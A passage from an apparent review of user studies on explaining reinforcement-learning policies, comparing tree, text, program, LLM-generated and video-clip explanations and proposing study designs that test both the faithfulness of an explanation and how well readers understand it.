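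The questions in the appendix also don't fit the tree printed there. They list values for features 2, 4 and 12, such as 6,909.615 for feature 2. The printed tree begins by testing whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, so a participant with only the listed values couldn't take the first step. The feature values in the paper's worked examples for this game are far smaller, at most 12.54. Perhaps the participants saw an earlier tree. The charts are therefore weak evidence that people can follow the printed tree.

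Even with matching questions, this study would test how well participants understand the tree, not the neural policy, because it scores each answer against the tree's output. If a participant matches the tree in 95% of states and the tree matches the network in 80%, the participant could match the network in 75% to 85% of states.

Tracing also requires little understanding of the game. The features are unnamed numbers from an image-processing network, a limitation that Qian and colleagues acknowledge. A participant could answer all four questions correctly without knowing whether a ghost was nearby.

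### One policy in four formats

*Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) explains a policy that is itself a tree of depth three, so its experiment has no surrogate error. The policy drove a simulated car on a highway. Tambwekar and Gombolay recruited 231 people online and showed each of them the policy in one of four formats: the tree, a paragraph generated from it, a simplified and indented version of that text, or a program of if-else statements. All four contain the same rules, so differences between the groups reflect the format and not faithfulness.

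Participants watched eight-second clips of the car and chose its next moves from five options, such as moving right and speeding up. They did this for four questions without an explanation, then repeated the task with one, and stated their confidence each time. The score was

score = Σ cₐδₐ − Σ c_bδ_b,

where a and b stand for after and before the explanation, δ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and c is the confidence, from 0.2 to 1. Someone who moves from a wrong answer with confidence 0.4 to a correct one with confidence 0.8 gains 1.2 points. Someone who repeats a wrong answer with more confidence loses points.

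After adjusting for the first round, Tambwekar and Gombolay found that people with the tree answered about 1.3 more of the four questions correctly than people with the simplified text, and 1.1 more than people with the paragraph. On the weighted score, people with the tree scored 2.5 points higher than people with the simplified text, and people with the program scored 1.4 points higher. Yet participants rated the simplified text as more useful than either the tree or the program, so a developer who relied on those ratings would have dropped the tree, the format that helped people most.

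The best format may depend on the reader. The simplified text did better relative to the tree and the program among participants who knew less computer science. But only 46 participants reported any computer science experience, and they rated it themselves. Everyone received some explanation in the second round, so the study can compare formats but can't separate the benefit of an explanation from the benefit of practice.

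Trust didn't differ significantly between the formats. Ratings in the study also changed for a reason unrelated to the explanation. Before the questions, each participant watched a one-minute video of the car either reaching a finish line or crashing. The same policy produced both videos. People who saw the crash had a worse attitude towards the agent, but their prediction scores were no worse. Tambwekar and Gombolay also saw signs that the video affected trust, though the data didn't meet the assumptions of the statistical test.

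### Text that a language model writes from a tree

People like text but predict better with a tree, so one option is to have a language model turn the tree into better text. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) used DAgger to fit a tree to an agent's behaviour. To explain an action in a given state, they gave a language model the tree's path for that state, a description of the task and a few sample explanations.

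Zhang and colleagues' main test was a simulated rescue mission in which a medic and an engineer move between 20 rooms. The agents followed hand-written policies, so the researchers knew the correct explanations. Under "Search", the agents explore every room before they clear rubble or rescue victims. Under "Rescue", they deal with rubble and victims as soon as they find them. Under "Fixed", they ignore both and follow a set route.

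GPT-4, a 2023 model, wrote explanations from the tree path, from a sample of the agent's recorded states and actions, or without either. It then used its own explanation to predict the agent's next action. An expert checked 20 cases for each figure below, so one case changes a figure by five percentage points.

| Policy and situation | Tree path | Recorded actions | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, goal several steps away | 95% | 60% | 65% |
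| Search, goal one step away | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| Search, ambiguous | 90% | 5% | 30% |
| Rescue, goal several steps away | 80% | 65% | 55% |
| Rescue, goal one step away | 40% | 75% | 65% |
| Rescue, ambiguous | 85% | 80% | 80% |
| Fixed | 40% | 65% | 35% |

In the ambiguous cases, Search and Rescue lead to the same current action but different next actions. GPT-4 tended to predict as if the agent were following Rescue, so without the tree path it did well when this was true and badly otherwise. The path helped less when the agent was about to reach its goal, because it contained only the tests behind the current action, which gave little information about the next one.

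In the "Fixed" row, GPT-4 made some correct predictions for the wrong reasons. It noticed from the recorded actions that the agent moved north and south, and it predicted 65% of the next actions correctly, but it identified the reason for the next action in none of these cases. Scoring only the predictions would have ranked these explanations above those based on the tree path, which identified the agent's strategy 80% of the time.

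Zhang and colleagues also checked the explanations for hallucinations, meaning false statements, and charted the rates without stating percentages. Explanations based on the tree path had far fewer hallucinations than the others. Those based on recorded actions sometimes had more than those based on neither. Hallucination rates did not correlate significantly with prediction accuracy.

Twenty-nine participants, mostly university students, then predicted an agent's next move before and after reading an explanation. The explanation was a language model's text based on the tree path, a text based on the recorded actions, a template that listed the tests on the path, or a text by a human expert. Participants predicted significantly better with the language model's path-based text than with the recorded-action text, the template or no explanation.

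The size of the benefit is unclear, because the main text and the appendix give the same three odds ratios for different comparisons. Compared with no explanation, path-based text multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4 according to the main text and by 14 according to the appendix. If half the answers were correct without an explanation, these ratios would raise the share to 80% or 93%. Accuracy with the expert's text wasn't significantly different, but that test used only 16 pairs of differing answers and could easily have missed a real difference.

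As with the highway car, people's preferences didn't match what helped them. They liked the recorded-action text about as much as the path-based text, although it helped much less with prediction. In interviews, some said they knew it didn't fit the agent's strategy but thought it could be valid for another policy. They also preferred the expert's text to the path-based text.

Participants' reports of false information had no significant relation to the hallucinations present. The data are too imprecise to support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that people can't reliably detect hallucinations. The odds ratio was 1.62, and the standard error they report implies a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 10, which includes quite good detection. Still, the study shows that nobody should assume users will catch the errors. The hallucinations also had no significant effect on prediction accuracy, so good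 predictions didn't show that the text was true.

The system gives an explanation only when the tree and the agent choose the same action. The trees matched the agents 83% to 100% of the time in the rescue mission, 78% in Pacman and 75% in BabyAI, a grid navigation task. A BabyAI user would therefore get no explanation for about a quarter of actions.

The prompt for the rescue mission describes the features on the path to the language model as "directly related to why the agent chose its action". If Tree A braked because a long gap was closing fast, this prompt would present the long gap as one of the reasons, even though that test is redundant. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations may not reflect the agent's real decision process, but argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful. That standard is reasonable for a teammate who needs to anticipate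 the agent's next move, but not for an engineer who has to repair the policy.

### Watching an agent instead of reading about it

A user can also learn about a policy from selected clips of its behaviour. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, using neural agents trained to play Pacman. Some participants watched clips of states the agent was likely to visit. Others watched clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a method that uses the differences between the agent's Q-values to find states where the choice of action matters. In half of the conditions, the clips also had saliency maps laid over the game to show which parts of the screen influenced the agent.

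Huber and colleagues asked participants to choose the better of two agents and to describe an agent's strategy. Participants did better on both tasks with clips of important states, and were more satisfied with them. Saliency maps helped people recognise some aspects of a strategy but mostly made no significant difference. This is consistent with the earlier work they review. In that work, saliency maps helped people predict an image classifier's output, but people were still right only about 60% of the time, and two studies of game-playing agents found no clear benefit for predicting actions.

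Clips accurately record what an agent did, but the choice of clips can hide a fault. In the braking example, mistakes are serious when the gap is short. A summary that chooses clips only by importance would therefore show short gaps, where the faulty clone and a correct driver both brake. Viewers would rightly judge the two to be almost equally good, since the clone's mistake does so little harm, but they wouldn't discover that the clone ignores closing speed. Clips in which the two drivers act differently would be better for revealing that fault.

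### Testing the reader and the explanation together

As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, good performance by users doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. Participants may predict well because they already know how such a car tends to behave. They can also predict badly from a perfectly faithful explanation, as the people with the highway text did, so you can't tell from accuracy alone whether the explanation or the reader is at fault.

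The choice of questions can separate the two. Suppose participants must predict the actions of the clone that brakes only when the gap is short. One group reads the true explanation, "It brakes when the gap is short", and another reads a false one, "It brakes when it is closing fast". The table shows how often each group would be right if everyone applied their explanation correctly and, in brackets, if they misapplied it 15% of the time.

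| States in the questions | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Only (1,1) and (0,0) | 100% (85%) | 100% (85%) |
| The usual road | 100% (85%) | 80% (71%) |
| Only (1,0) and (0,1) | 100% (85%) | 0% (15%) |

Questions from the first row can show whether people understand the sentence, but not whether it is true of the clone. On the usual road, a careful reader of the false explanation scores 80%, close to the 85% of a careless reader of the true one. Only the questions in the last row clearly distinguish the true explanation from the false one.

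A study that tests both whether an explanation is faithful and whether people understand it should record three actions for every question: the one the policy takes, the one the explanation implies, and the one the participant predicts. If the first two differ, the explanation is wrong. If the last two differ, the participant misread the explanation. One group should get a false explanation that matches the true one in length and style, and another should get no explanation, to show how much people can guess from experience.

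Participants should also predict what the policy would do if one feature changed, such as whether the car would still brake if the gap were long. The researcher can check the answer by making that change and running the policy. This tests whether participants have learned which features determine the action, as well as which action to expect.

Every explanation in Tambwekar and Gombolay's study was exact, so the study tested only how well people used the explanations, not whether the explanations were faithful. Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing both, since they knew the agents' rules and included ambiguous states where different strategies lead to different next moves. But their false explanations were mistakes the language model made, so they could differ from the true ones in style and detail as well as accuracy.

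The same design can work for a network whose rule nobody knows. The researcher can turn each explanation into a rule, search for states where that rule and the network choose different actions, and include those states among the questions.
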